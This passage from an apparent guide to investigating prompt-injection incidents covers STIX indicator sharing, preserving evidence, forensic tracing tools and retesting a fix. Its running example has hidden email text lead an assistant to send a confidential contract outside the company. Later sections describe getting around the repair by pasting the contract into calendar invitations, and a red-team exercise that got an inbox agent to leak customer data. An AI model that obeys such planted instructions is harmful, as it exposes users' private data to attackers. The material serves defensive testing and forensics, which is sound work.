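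Defenders also can't learn from the classification what to look for in the logs. MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, is meant to link attack techniques to the traces they leave, but its pages for two of the four techniques, *Indirect* and *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, list no traces yet. For now, defenders have to rely on the observed indicators in the attempt records.

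### Sharing indicators in the STIX format

STIX is a standard format that lets security tools at different organisations exchange information about threats. It has built-in objects for things such as files and internet domains. An "indicator" object adds a search pattern that tools can use to look for the same thing in the recipient's logs.

STIX has no built-in object for a prompt, so dogesec proposes a custom one that contains only the prompt's text. A separate indicator holds the search pattern, a category and a confidence score, and a third object links the indicator to an ATLAS technique. However, the recipient's software also has to support the custom object.

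The email attack shows how little of a finding fits this format. In a real attack, the outside address would be the most useful detail to share, but in a test it belongs to the assessor and nobody else will see it. An exact copy of the hidden text would stop matching once an attacker reworded the text.

The most durable sign is a sequence in which an assistant reads an email from outside and then sends a message to an address in that email. dogesec warns that context of this kind, such as what a system can do, is hard to express in STIX. The assessor can describe the sequence in ordinary text, but the recipient would have to turn it into a search by hand. The assessor should also label the indicator as a test result, or recipients may think someone is carrying out real attacks.

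### Preserving and restricting evidence

Assessors need to save raw outputs immediately because the model may not produce them again. If attempt A-17 had a 10% chance of success, ten repeats would all fail about 35% of the time.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence by how quickly it disappears, so that investigators can collect the most fragile evidence first. The contents of the processor's working memory may last for less than one request. The full text that the model received, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents, usually disappears with the request unless the system logs it. Document stores last longer but keep changing, while the model's weights and training data are the most stable. Before the test begins, an assessor therefore has to arrange to capture the most fragile evidence.

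Stopping an attack can destroy evidence. CoSAI suggests resetting an assistant's memory to contain some attacks, but the memory may hold the only copy of the malicious instruction. CoSAI therefore recommends making copies first and keeping a chain of custody, a log of everyone who has handled the evidence. A hash of each copy will reveal later changes, but it can't show that the copy was complete.

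As with ordinary logs, the assessor can restrict access to the original files and give most readers a version without personal data, passwords or access keys. Testing with made-up mailboxes avoids most of this work. If a real password leaks during a test, the company should change it, because removing it from the record doesn't make it secret again.

Working attack text needs similar care because an attacker could use it. The developer needs the text to repair the system, and an outside reviewer needs it to repeat the test, so the record of attempt A-17 refers to a restricted file, while the finding record describes the method in general terms. A repair doesn't necessarily make the text safe to publish, since the same email may still work on other companies' assistants.

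CoSAI warns that AI tools for analysing evidence can become targets. If an investigator asks an AI assistant to summarise the file for A-17, the assistant will also read the hidden instruction. The assistant should therefore run in a sealed-off environment that cannot send anything out.

### What investigators can reconstruct

In a planned test, the assessor knows which email contained the attack, but after a real attack, investigators have to work this out from whatever evidence they can get. The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, warns that an organisation may shut down more of its systems than necessary if it can't tell how far an incident has spread.

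Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that conclusions depend mainly on the investigator's access. In their hypothetical case, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and makes an unauthorised transaction. Three organisations investigate:

| Investigator | Main evidence | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (white-box) | Weights and training data | Poisoned training examples are linked to the behaviour | High |
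| Financial firm (grey-box) | Prompts, logs, retrieved documents and tool calls | The suspicious document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour | Medium |
| Regulator (black-box) | Inputs and outputs | The assistant behaved harmfully, but the cause is unclear | Low |

Nobody has yet tested this scheme on a collection of real investigations. The ranking also suits poisoning better than prompt injection. In the email attack, the company's logs would be far more useful than the model's weights, so a provider with full access to the model but no copy of the email might learn less than its customer.

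*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the evidence that AI systems leave behind, concludes that established methods can show what an AI system did, but that linking an action to the input that caused it requires new methods. This link is easy to make in the email attack, because the outside address appears in both the hidden text and the assistant's email. If the hidden text had instead said to send the contract to "the usual partner", there would be no matching address.

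Missing links between records can also lead to unsupported conclusions. In one of the saved runs that Yun and colleagues used, an agent in a simulated bank read a bill, paid the account named in it and gave "in-3" as its source. The bill may well be in-3, but only a table that matches such labels to records can confirm it.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to identify the agents' sources. In 28 cases, the answer depended on a table. Without it, Sonnet named sources without adequate support in 26 cases, and 22 of those answers happened to be right. With the table, it gave correct and supported answers in 24 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no mistakes, and it correctly gave no answer when the table was missing. The study covers only 64 cases from one simulated environment, but its results are a good reason to save such tables and to check a model's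 reconstruction against the records.

Even a complete log of an agent's actions may not show how malicious content got in. In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) describe a research agent that produced a false report about a company's shares. An analyst could use the agent's log to narrow the cause to a poisoned document collection. But the log didn't record which line of the program had loaded the document, so 1,518 places in the code were still possible.

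The tool Origin found the right place in all eight incidents tested. It works on applications whose program fixes the order of the steps, so it wouldn't cover an email assistant that chooses its own next action. A simpler precaution is to log the name of each file just before the program loads it.

*AgentTracer* (2026) starts from a suspicious tool call and works backwards. In 94.17% of cases, it found where the attack entered, using logs that also contained 9,000 harmless tool calls. But someone has to identify the suspicious call first. After an attack like A-17, which raised no alert, an investigator would have no call to start from until somebody noticed the contract had leaked.

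### Retesting a repair

To check the repair, the assessor first runs the same 60 emails on the new version, with the same settings, judge and definition of success. None succeeds, but by the rule of three, the true success rate for emails like these could still be as high as 5%.

This result depends on how the test handles the new approval requests. The assistant still tried to send the contract in five of the 60 runs, and a script simulating the user refused each time. Real users may be less careful, since people in Anthropic's coding study rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If the company's employees did no better, about four of the five attempts would succeed. The retest record should therefore give the number of approval requests as well as successes.

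The retest also needs new attacks. PromptRiskDB describes an exercise in which researchers from the security company Zenity attacked an AI agent that managed an email inbox. They got it to reveal its tools and data sources, then to email them private customer data. Microsoft fixed the problem and the researchers' prompts stopped working, but other prompts may still work.

The assessor therefore writes 60 new emails that try to get around the repair, and two succeed. Both tell the assistant to paste the contract into a calendar invitation, which version 4.3 sends without asking the user. The finding stays open until the approval check covers invitations too.

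The assessor should also test ordinary use, including legitimate emails to new addresses, which the repair interrupts. The monitor needs a separate repair and retest, because asking users for approval does not help it detect the attacks it missed.
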